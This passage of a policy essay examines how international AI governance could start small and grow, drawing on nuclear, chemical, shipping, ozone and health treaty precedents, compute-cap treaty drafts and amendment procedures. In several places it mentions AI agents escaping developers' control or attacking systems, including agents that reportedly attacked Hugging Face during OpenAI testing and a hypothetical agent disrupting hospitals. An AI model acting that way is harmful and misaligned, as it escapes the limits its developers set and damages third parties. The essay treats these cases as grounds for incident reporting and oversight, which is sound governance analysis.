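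AI already has one framework convention, which the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization, opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the EU, the United States, Japan and Canada. According to Digital Watch's summary of a panel, Jasper Finke, who helped shape the convention, said negotiators had too little time for specific rules and settled for abstract principles. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effect. The private-sector exemption leaves a large gap because frontier developers are private companies.

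The most developed proposal for a wider convention comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would begin with a conference of the parties and leave other institutions to later protocols, so that states could agree quickly. Their convention looks modest, but the safety protocol they want to attach to it is not. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

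- Systems of negligible risk need no international rules.
- Those of manageable risk need a licence, which national authorities may issue under common global standards.
- Developers may build and run systems of the next level, which the proposal calls "tolerable", only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody may build systems of unacceptable risk until safety methods improve.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also suggest that states accept monitoring of AI facilities under their control, and that a core group could adopt the protocol before others join. They want the protocol as soon as possible, not after a crisis, because they think AI could endanger public safety worldwide within a few years. But if negotiations on the protocol stalled, the convention's members would have a conference with very little to do. A body that receives incident reports would at least have work, staff and evidence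 during the delay.

Villalobos and Maas propose four ways to keep a convention from ending up without substance. States could write detailed duties into the convention wherever they already agree, as the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste did for shipments while leaving liability to a protocol. They could commit to negotiating a list of named protocols, perhaps by set dates, and make access to their markets depend on compliance. If full verification is impossible at the start, they could create a basic system that the conference may develop without a protocol. This last suggestion is in effect an enabling clause inside a framework convention. It is the most useful of the four for anyone starting small because it spares members the decade or two that protocols have tended to take.

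### What a small AI body could do first

Published plans for small bodies often give more detail on size and membership than on powers. Robinson, a specialist in science diplomacy, imagines an International AI Agency that would start small, like the IAEA, with around 70 staff, and grow as it earned credibility. He would have the US and China first reach an agreement on AI in nuclear command systems, possibly by 2028. CIGI's *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024) proposes that private donors set up a temporary body. Donors could do this without a treaty, but without one they could not write a clause that binds states.

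A body's early work affects what its members can plausibly ask of it later. Incident reports lead naturally to investigations, because staff who read a vague account of a serious failure will want the logs, then interviews, then a visit. An enabling clause could provide for all of these, and the hard negotiation would be over whose request activates it. If only the developer's home state can ask, the US government decides whether anyone examines an American company. Letting a state that suffered the damage ask would make the power much more useful, but the United States and China would be much less likely to sign. As a compromise, the injured state could ask, and the developer's home state would have to accept or explain its refusal by a deadline. Companies would also resist, since reports reveal weaknesses to rivals and to people who might sue.

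Shared test methods could grow into certification, and certification into a licence that a developer needs before it sells a model. The IAEA is a fairly close precedent, since under Article III.A.6 of its Statute it sets safety standards for its own operations and can provide for their application elsewhere when states request it. Few governments would object to shared test methods, but the network of national testing institutes has already taken that step, so a new body would add little at the start. Opposition would come over the licence, which OpenAI was careful to keep separate from the common standards it proposed. China would distrust standards that American institutes wrote, and poorer countries might fear that certification would become another barrier to getting the technology.

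A register of large training runs would record who plans to train a model, where, and with how much computing power. Of the four tasks, only this one would tell governments about a dangerous system before anyone had built it. It could also lead to the strongest powers, first to check declarations against what data centres are doing and eventually to refuse permission for a run. Nuclear inspectors do similar checks when they compare operating records with the material they find. For these reasons the register would meet the most resistance. The United States and China would be disclosing the pace of a strategic programme to each other, and cloud companies would be disclosing their customers' plans. The scientists who met in Venice included model registration in their minimal set of measures, but it is a poor founding task if both powers refuse it, because the body needs their participation.

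A list of officials who can be reached at any hour in an emergency would cost almost nothing, and hardly any state would openly oppose it. The United States and China already have a channel, though they may prefer to keep it to themselves. The list could grow into a duty to notify other states within hours, then a duty to help them and a right to call an urgent meeting. It would prepare the body for inspections less than the other tasks would, because maintaining it would not train investigators or build up evidence between emergencies.

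Founders who want both wide membership and room to grow would probably do best to require all members to report incidents and maintain emergency contacts. They could leave the register of training runs to a clause like Article III.A.5, under which members willing to disclose their runs could ask the body to keep a register for them, without Washington or Beijing having to agree first.

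## Protocols drafted before the crisis

A shelf-ready protocol is a text that states can adopt later, whether or not an international body exists, unlike an enabling clause, which gives such a body a power to use later. After a disaster, governments' willingness to sign an agreement may last only a few months, and officials who start without a draft can spend that time arguing about definitions. A prepared text lets them go straight to the points on which governments still disagree.

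Prepared texts differ in how far governments have committed themselves. Researchers or campaigners write expert drafts, which take few resources to produce and can be as ambitious as their writers like because no government has to agree to them. Negotiated texts come from officials or government-appointed experts who have already argued over the wording. They show roughly what several states could accept, though none of those states has promised anything.

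A dormant agreement commits governments the most. They adopt it in calm times, but it takes effect only when an agreed event or vote activates it. For example, the EU adopted a directive on temporary protection for refugees in 2001 and first activated it in March 2022, about a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also be a dormant agreement, since states would promise now to halt dangerous training once a specified condition is met.

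### The Chernobyl conventions

The two conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster grew out of earlier negotiated texts, and some of the ideas in those texts were already old. In 1963 the Nordic countries and the IAEA agreed on mutual help after radiation accidents, and in 1967 the agency sent similar model agreements to all its members. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Nordic agreement was still the only such agreement between the agency and its members nearly twenty years later, though many European neighbours had made arrangements with each other.

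Interest revived in 1982, when the IAEA asked governments how they would cope with a major radiation accident. Of the 56 that answered, 44 said they might need outside help, according to the American congressional auditor GAO (1985). Experts met that June and recommended that states make arrangements in advance. One group then wrote guidelines on mutual assistance, which the agency published in January 1984 as INFCIRC/310. Another group, with experts and observers from nineteen countries including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 to work out when and how a state should warn its neighbours. Its advice appeared in January 1985 as INFCIRC/321, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

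Under these non-binding guidelines, a state should report any event that might send radioactive material across a border and could be of "radiological safety significance". It should keep contact points open day and night. After an accident, it should tell its neighbours which facility was involved, what happened and when, what the release contained, the weather conditions and the protective measures it had taken.

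Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation on 28 April, and Moscow acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors called for a group of government experts to draft two agreements, taking both sets of guidelines into account. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted the conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

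The conventions also took effect quickly, because each needed the consent of only three states. Three states consented to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on the day it opened for signature, and it took effect on 27 October. The convention on assistance followed in February 1987.

The notification convention takes a good deal from the guidelines. Its first article describes the kind of release that states must report in almost the same words, its list of facts to pass on is nearly the same, and both require contact points that are always available. The experts of 1984 had mostly pictured a reactor near a border, so for practical purposes they tied the warning to emergency planning zones, the areas around a plant for which authorities prepare protective measures. No such zone around Chernobyl would have reached Sweden. The negotiators kept the general test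 but corrected the guidelines by dropping the zones and making the IAEA a channel that passes warnings on to any state that may be affected.

### How much the drafts explain

The fallout from Chernobyl, rather than the existing drafts, made governments want a treaty. The notification guidelines had been in print for fifteen months before the explosion, and the model assistance agreements for almost nineteen years, without leading to a general convention. The Option Space compares Chernobyl with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which released a negligible amount of radiation and harmed no other country. After that accident, the IAEA strengthened its voluntary programmes, but states did not agree on a treaty. Chernobyl contaminated land from Belarus to Scandinavia and Germany, so many governments had their own reasons to demand a warning next time.

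The IAEA's standing also mattered. According to The Option Space, Moscow probably would not have attended a conference called by a Western government, and Western governments probably would not have trusted one called by Moscow. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, which employed both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. In the newsletter's view, the work would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The effect of the agency's standing is hard to separate from that of the drafts, since the agency had commissioned the guidelines.

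The drafts probably explain why the experts needed less than four weeks in Vienna, but the duties were light enough that the experts might have finished as quickly without a draft. Each government judges for itself whether an accident is significant enough to report and whether it can send help. It can also opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. The notification convention's list of covered activities omits nuclear weapons, and a state "may" report accidents outside the list but does not have to. The same governments did not adopt a convention on the harder question of how safely to run their reactors until 1994.

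Asked what the convention would have changed in April, IAEA head Hans Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realize that contamination would leave the country. If he was telling the truth, an obligation would have helped less than Blix suggested, because a state has to make the same judgement to know that it must notify others. An AI developer could likewise fail to report an escaped agent because it underestimated the danger.

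### Three conditions for a usable draft

Wilkinson and colleagues, in their Chatham House paper, set three conditions for shelf-ready protocols. States must agree in advance on the core, which consists of the protocol's scope, the main obligations, the vocabulary, how members will carry out the obligations and, in general terms, how they will handle non-compliance. The remaining parts should come in modules that negotiators can select and adapt to the crisis, with a procedure for amending the text afterwards. Governments must be able to use existing enforcement channels, with or without new ones.

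These conditions are sensible, but much easier to meet for some subjects than others. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that drafters put off questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until states approve the text, because governments find it easier to start when they don't have to settle the most contentious points. That works for a notification protocol, where there is little to put off. In an AI treaty with inspections, governments would be putting off the most important questions, and would still be divided on them when a crisis came.

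Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They say the United States had led the writing of a complete draft years before governments were ready to agree, which let governments act relatively quickly once they were ready. They also credit informal discussions, held alongside the formal talks, in which countries could try out positions without committing to them. Wilkinson and colleagues think the UN's Global Dialogue could do the same for AI.

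The history of the HFC talks only partly supports the case for drafting protocols before a crisis. By 2015 governments had four competing proposals before them, one from Canada, Mexico and the United States, and others from the EU, India and a group of island states. In Kigali they had to work out different timetables for different countries. Most developing countries agreed to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024, while India and several others got until 2028. No disaster set the date of the agreement. The case shows that early drafts help governments negotiating inside an existing treaty, but it is weak evidence of how a draft would fare in an emergency.

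Wilkinson and colleagues also mention procedures that organizations could activate without a new agreement between states. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's office for digital technologies could write a procedure for cross-border AI incidents. A narrow AI body could also prepare such procedures within its mandate.

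### Two drafts that would cap AI training

The two most detailed AI treaty texts are expert drafts, and both go far beyond a narrow mandate. Miotti (2023) proposed a short treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* while working at the AI company Conjecture. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a much longer text for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, but want the measures ready for when leaders decide to act.

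Both drafts measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. MIRI's *Summary* sets out the fifteen articles of the 2025 draft.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Lighter controls | National regulation above 10²¹ FLOP | International approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP |
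| Models already in use | Banned if above the cap | Allowed |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | States move all but small clusters into monitored facilities |
| International agency | Parties promise to negotiate one | A technical body under a council of the United States and China |
| Review | At least once a year | Every three years |

Signing either draft would by itself require little, since the main duties begin when the treaty enters into force. Miotti's would enter into force sixty days after any two states had ratified it. Its parties would then have to prohibit the possession and use of every system above the cap. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was already more than ten times over the cap, and MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models had passed ten times the cap by 2025. A country that joined today would have to shut down most of the leading AI services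 on its territory before there was an international agency to check that others had done the same.

MIRI's draft would leave those services running but stop companies from training their successors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used four to five times as much training as the draft permits, so companies could not train even another model of that class. States would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives states 120 days from entry into force to do this. The 2025 draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve permitted training above the lower threshold.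 It also restricts research that would make training more efficient and allows inspections at short notice.

MIRI suggests that governments reach this agreement in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each began tracking its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, disclose what their most powerful systems can do, and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate limits that each side can verify and test the verification methods. Finally, they would turn the limits into an agreement that other countries can join.

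The incident channel between Washington and Beijing covers part of the second step. Advance notice of training runs would go well beyond that channel, and neither government has publicly shown interest in a cap. MIRI's draft also requires much of the outside access to models that Chatham House thinks China cannot accept. The middle powers behind the September Call come closest because they are interested in capability thresholds, but they have not asked for a limit on training.

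### The biological weapons protocol

The draft protocol to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the best test of whether a nearly finished text survives until a crisis, and it failed. The convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that states comply. From 1995 a group open to all the convention's parties negotiated the protocol to add one. Under it, states would have declared their relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete text of about 200 pages.

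That July the United States rejected the draft protocol. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the protocol would not improve the ability to detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He added that the United States could not support the text even with changes. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

Eight weeks later, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and politicians, and five people died. The protocol was as ready as such a text could be, and the government that had blocked it had now suffered a biological attack. Yet at a conference of the parties in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference broke up without a final declaration. The attack gave Washington no reason to reconsider, because it objected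 to what the protocol required, not to how quickly states could adopt it.

The nuclear guidelines of the 1980s called for states to notify other countries after an accident, while the biological protocol called for them to let foreign inspectors into military laboratories and drug factories in peacetime. MIRI's draft goes further than the biological protocol. If the comparison holds, years of drafting would not bring the United States or China closer to accepting it unless a disaster also changed their view of the drawbacks of inspections. A draft AI notification protocol would have much better prospects.

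### What can go wrong with a ready text

A protocol drafted before a crisis can be designed for a different kind of crisis from the one that occurs. The biological protocol was meant to expose states' weapons programmes, but the anthrax letters did not come from one. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so while OpenAI was testing them. A strict cap on training might have prevented the development of such a capable model, but neither AI draft focuses on how developers should isolate models during testing. The most useful provision in that case might have been one of Miotti's smallest, an international hotline for AI threats.

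A notification protocol modeled on the 1986 nuclear accident convention would fit such an incident better, though the trigger for reporting would be harder to define. The convention could tie the duty to report to a physical release that other countries could measure, as a Swedish plant did after Chernobyl. An attack by an AI agent may look like ordinary hacking until the developer examines its own records. The drafters would need a test that applies before anyone is certain of the cause, such as a reasonable suspicion that a system acted outside the limits its developer had set.

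Governments acting in haste can also adopt a bad clause. Under Article XII of the 2025 draft, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, attack the facilities with cyber or military means. The annotated version allows such attacks even on states that never joined the treaty. Diplomats would normally argue over that article for months, but frightened governments with a complete text in front of them might accept it with the rest, even though the annotated version says its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and calls its numbers guesses. Drafters could reduce this danger by following Chatham House's advice on modules and putting the use of force in a separate document, so that states could adopt the reporting rules without signing it.

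The other risk is that most states have no part in the writing. MIRI's 2025 draft gives decisions to a council of the United States and China, which may later admit others. The annotated version has a fifteen-member council, with reserved seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Either way, countries such as India, Brazil or Kenya would receive a text written by others and have little time to object, because they would be responding during an emergency. The IAEA partly avoided this in 1986 by expanding the group of countries involved from nineteen to 62 before anyone voted. That took one summer because the agency already had the members, the meeting rooms and the staff.

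The earlier, smaller group of nineteen countries included the Soviet Union, so when its reactor exploded, its neighbours asked it to sign rules that its own experts had helped to write. A narrow AI body could begin drafting a notification protocol in its first year, and it would want American and Chinese engineers in the drafting group for the same reason, even if their governments had neither joined nor promised anything.

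## Amendments that bind without fresh ratification

Even if a notification protocol were already written, the members of an AI body would have to ratify it and each later change, unless the founders had provided a faster way to amend. Several older treaties let the parties vote to change part of the text, usually a technical annex. These changes take effect without going back to every parliament. Parliaments consent once, when they approve the treaty that contains the procedure.

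### Why ordinary amendments stall

Drafters learned from a shipping treaty how difficult ordinary amendment can be. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for merchant ships, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London, administers it. Governments adopted the first version in 1914, after the loss of the Titanic, and the fourth in June 1960. The 1960 text entered into force in May 1965, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*. It needed only fifteen acceptances to do so, seven of them from states with large merchant fleets. An amendment needed acceptances from two-thirds of the parties. With 75 parties, fifty governments would have to accept a new rule on fire doors before it could apply.

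The IMO explains that amending such a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force, which led to long delays. Governments adopted several amendments to the 1960 convention between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances to enter into force. Few of the governments that had not accepted them were probably opposed. Ministers had little reason to treat fire doors as urgent, and doing nothing blocked an amendment just as refusing it did.

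Governments eventually gave up on amending the SOLAS convention and wrote a new one. The 1974 text included the amendments agreed until then and added tacit acceptance, as UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* recounts. Under this rule, an amendment enters into force on a set date unless enough parties object before then. But the new convention needed ordinary ratification, and it did not enter into force until May 1980. Founders of an AI body who left out a fast amendment procedure might need a new treaty to add one.

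### Tacit acceptance at sea

Article VIII of the 1974 convention requires the IMO to circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must approve the text, with at least a third of all parties present. Governments then have two years to object, unless the same majority sets a shorter period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends for all parties except those that objected.

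If a government objects to an amendment, the other parties no longer have to recognize its ships' safety certificates on the point that the amendment covers, so those ships may have trouble in foreign ports. The government can keep its old rules, but its shipowners will probably ask it to accept the amendment.

The procedure gives governments a predictable date for amendments to take effect, though not always an early one. According to i-law, amendments that the committee adopted in June 2015 took effect in January 2017, while those of May 2016 took effect in January 2020. Governments have also used the procedure for more than small technical matters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they adopted a new chapter on protecting ships and ports from terrorism in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. Security against terrorists was largely a new subject for the convention, but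 tacit acceptance covered the new rules because governments put them in the annex, where it applied to every chapter except the first.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

If members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer vote to tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, the decision binds even those who voted against it. The Protocol calls such a change an adjustment.

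Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* lets the parties adjust the figure for how much damage each listed chemical does to ozone, and the size and timing of the cuts. The secretariat sends out proposals at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus and may vote by two-thirds only as a last resort. There is no objection period afterwards, and the decision takes effect for all parties six months after the UN, which keeps the treaty, circulates it, according to the paragraph quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A government that cannot accept the result has to leave the Protocol, which takes a year's notice.

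At first the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which protected the big industrial economies. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to an amendment that replaced this test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, according to the text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Developing countries gained a collective veto in return for accepting that a vote could bind them.

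The 1987 treaty was modest. It covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used mainly in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Its parties agreed to cut CFCs to half of 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s and to freeze halons (EUR-Lex, *Montreal Protocol*). They later tightened these targets by adjustment. New chemicals or new kinds of duty required amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. At several meetings the parties adopted both adjustments and amendments. The phase-out dates below are for developed countries.

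| Meeting | Adjustments | In force | Amendment | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 | March 1991 | Adds more CFCs and two solvents, and creates a fund for developing countries | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | September 1993 | Adds HCFCs (the first substitutes for CFCs) and the pesticide methyl bromide | June 1994 |
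| Montreal, September 1997 | End methyl bromide by 2005 | June 1998 | Requires licences for trade in the chemicals | November 1999 |

The adjustments took eight to ten months to bind every party. The amendments took nineteen to twenty-six months to bind the first twenty or so states, and others joined much later. China, for example, did not ratify the 1997 amendment until 2010. The Kigali limits on HFCs also required an amendment because the Protocol had not previously covered those gases.

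The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody has seen how a state would behave after losing a vote. The possibility of a vote may still have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise. Chemical companies also helped by finding substitutes, which made each new deadline cost less than governments had feared. A country that has to slow its most advanced AI work has no substitute to buy, so it would be much less willing to let other countries set the timetable.

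The parties to the Protocol also did not need a disaster before each step. They acted on the regular scientific assessments that the treaty requires. The Protocol is the best example of a modest treaty that became strict, which is encouraging for starting small, but it grew mostly through evidence, which is awkward for a body designed to grow after crises.

### Listing the nerve agents used in Salisbury

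On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both barely survived. Britain identified the poison as A-234, one of a group of nerve agents called Novichoks, and blamed Russia, according to ChemistryViews. Moscow denied involvement. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had never put Novichoks on its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection.

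An ordinary amendment to that convention is close to impossible when a great power is unwilling. A majority of all parties must vote for it, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. Article XV provides a simpler route for changes to the list of chemicals and for administrative or technical changes to the annexes. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to decide whether to recommend a proposed change. If it does and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. An approved change binds every party, with no right to opt out.

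Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of banned chemicals. Russia objected until the other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals, according to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. On 27 November 2019 the conference approved both proposals without a vote, Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok* reported. The five families of chemicals they covered were the first additions since the convention took effect in 1997, Chemistry World noted. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, notified governments on 10 December, and the changes entered into force 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2020).

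The new rules came 27 months after the attack, and reaching agreement took nearly 21 of those months. The accused government still agreed to rules on the weapon that others said it had used, because the parties could decide what belonged on the list without deciding who was guilty. Members of an AI body might similarly find it easier to add a type of system to an annex after an incident than to agree on which developer or state was at fault.

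The change had a limited effect. The convention already prohibited poisoning someone with a Novichok, because it forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The listing added duties to declare the agents and accept inspections. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the convention's compliance problems or only masked them for a time. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

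### The rejected health amendments

The International Health Regulations govern how countries report and respond to disease outbreaks that may cross borders. The WHO's assembly of member states can amend them by a simple majority, though it usually seeks consensus. An amendment then binds every party that does not reject it by a deadline. A party can also accept part of an amendment and enter a reservation to the rest. Unlike in the shipping treaty, an amendment takes effect for the remaining parties no matter how many reject it, so countries can end up bound by different versions of the rules.

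Before COVID-19, the procedure hardly mattered. Members had amended the 2005 Regulations only once, in 2014, to change how long yellow fever vaccination remains valid, and the amendment was uncontroversial. In 2022 they shortened the timetable for later amendments, cutting the time states have to reject one from eighteen months to ten and the time before it takes effect from twenty-four months to twelve. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected even that change. Slovakia said it wanted to keep the longer period because it expected more far-reaching proposals.

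On 1 June 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted the largest revision of the International Health Regulations since 2005. The revision promotes fairer access to medicines, sets up a committee to oversee implementation and adds a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, so most had until 19 July 2025 to reject the revision before it took effect that September.

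Eleven states rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) did so because they had not completed the approval that their own constitutions or laws require. Several of these seven supported the changes. Canada praised the Regulations as a cornerstone of global health security, Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to reject the amendments, and Austria undertook to withdraw its rejection as soon as parliament had voted. Eight more countries, including France, Ireland and South Africa, accepted the amendments but asked for up to another year to adapt their laws.

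Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States gave no sign that they only needed more time. Argentina cited the legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel cited "current circumstances", and Italy gave no reason in its letter. The United States had been among the first to propose revising the Regulations and had endorsed the result under President Biden, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) describes. It reversed course under Trump. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department claimed that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. That is wrong, because the WHO's emergency recommendations under the Regulations are not binding. But the department also pointed out that the amendments would bind the United States unless it rejected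 them in time, even though the country was leaving the WHO. Officials who distrust an organization have good reason to dislike a rule that treats their silence as consent.

New Zealand, which still had the older and longer deadline, became the twelfth state to reject the revision in 2026. The government gave no official reason, according to Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a newsletter hostile to the amendments, but Foreign Minister Winston Peters wrote that decisions on New Zealanders' health should come "from Wellington, not Geneva". The United States had already left the WHO altogether on 22 January 2026, as HHS's *Joint Statement* (2026) announced.

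The shorter deadline was meant to make rejections irrelevant, but it caused some of them, because seven governments said no for lack of parliamentary time. A legislature can avoid this by approving changes in advance. In 1990 the US Congress instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to adopt any faster timetable the Montreal parties agreed to. American courts have been wary where Congress gave no such instruction. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a later decision of the Montreal parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, partly because it doubted that Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body.

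### An annex for AI models

Suppose a treaty founds an AI body and obliges members to make developers report serious incidents and any model that meets the criteria in an annex. At first, the annex covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier law. Members can change the annex by tacit acceptance, on the same terms as the shipping treaty. Then an agent running on a smaller model disrupts hospitals in three countries, and governments want to respond.

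| Change that members want | Tacit acceptance? |
|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations | Yes, since more developers would owe the same duty |
| Count the computing power used to train a model further after its first run | Yes, if the annex contains the counting rules |
| Add any model that passes a set test of hacking skill, however small it is | Only if the treaty lets the annex define models by capability as well as by computing power |
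| Shorten the deadline for reporting an incident from a week to a day | Only if the deadline is in the annex |
| Require outside testers to examine a model before release | No, because this is a new duty |
| Let the body's staff inspect data centres | No |
| Forbid training above a threshold | No |

The last three changes would need an ordinary amendment or a new protocol, unless the founding treaty already had an enabling clause for them. The third change matters most in this example. A threshold on computing power would miss the smaller model, much as the chemical schedules missed the agent that poisoned Navalny. A capability threshold would catch it only if members could agree on the test and keep it up to date. Founders would therefore do well to let the annex list models "by computing power, capability or other technical criteria", even if they begin with computing power alone.

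The EU already has a similar procedure for changing an AI threshold. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can amend that figure, and the new one takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But EU members share a parliament and a court and have long accepted laws they voted against, whereas a new AI body would start without any of this.

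Founders could stretch the procedure by copying the chemical schedules, which attach different duties to different lists. The treaty might require reporting for models in one category, outside testing for those in a second and a halt to training for those in a third. The last two categories would start empty, and members could fill them by tacit acceptance after a crisis. But each parliament would approve the power to halt training when it ratified the treaty, and would probably realize this. The treaty would no longer have a narrow mandate, and governments that want a small body because they reject a strong one would refuse to sign. The drafters of the chemical convention met the same resistance and kept the rules on challenge inspections out of the simplified procedure. These are inspections that one state can demand at short notice in another.

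Even the permitted changes would be slow. Under the shipping treaty's minimum periods, a new threshold would take two years: six months' notice, a year for objections and six months before it took effect. The chemical procedure takes about a year if nobody objects, and the health procedure takes at least sixteen months. AI developers release several new models in that time. Members could agree on shorter periods for an AI annex, but the health amendments suggest that many governments would then reject changes they supported, unless their parliaments had approved such updates in advance.

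The United States would have a strong position under any of these rules. It probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing power, so it could block a change alone if objections were weighted by computing power, as the shipping treaty weights them by tonnage. If objections were counted only by state, it could exempt itself, and the lower threshold would apply everywhere except in the country with the most important developers. A rule like Montreal's would bind the United States, but it would probably not join a treaty that contained one. Members could adopt the shipping treaty's penalty and refuse to recognize safety certificates for models from a country that had objected.

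## Review conferences as occasions for stronger rules

Even an easy amendment procedure has little effect until governments meet to use it. Many treaties schedule a review conference, usually every five years, at which the parties assess how the treaty is working and agree on changes. They normally try to adopt a final document, which can interpret the treaty, create working groups or record political promises, but does not change the treaty's text. An amendment conference meets to decide on specific new wording, which states must then usually ratify. Parties hold an extraordinary meeting after an event such as a reactor accident, and can use only the powers the treaty already gives them.

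### The record of three weapons treaties

Parties to the NPT have held eleven review conferences. They agreed on a full final document in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, and failed in 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026.

The 1995 conference was the most important. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent. Other states agreed in exchange for a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Once the treaty was permanent, those states had less to bargain with. The parties never carried out the Middle East resolution, and the 2015 conference broke down over it.

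The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a final document, about three months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Đỗ Hùng Việt, had written four drafts. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), objections from each side had removed much of the substance, including passages on North Korea and on human control over nuclear weapons. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) calls what remained "very modest". The delegates still could not agree on one paragraph, which stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons.

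The United States then proposed adopting the part on improving the review process as a separate decision. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China objected to separating one part of a package from the rest. The next conference is in 2031. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that delegates should not let such issues dominate.

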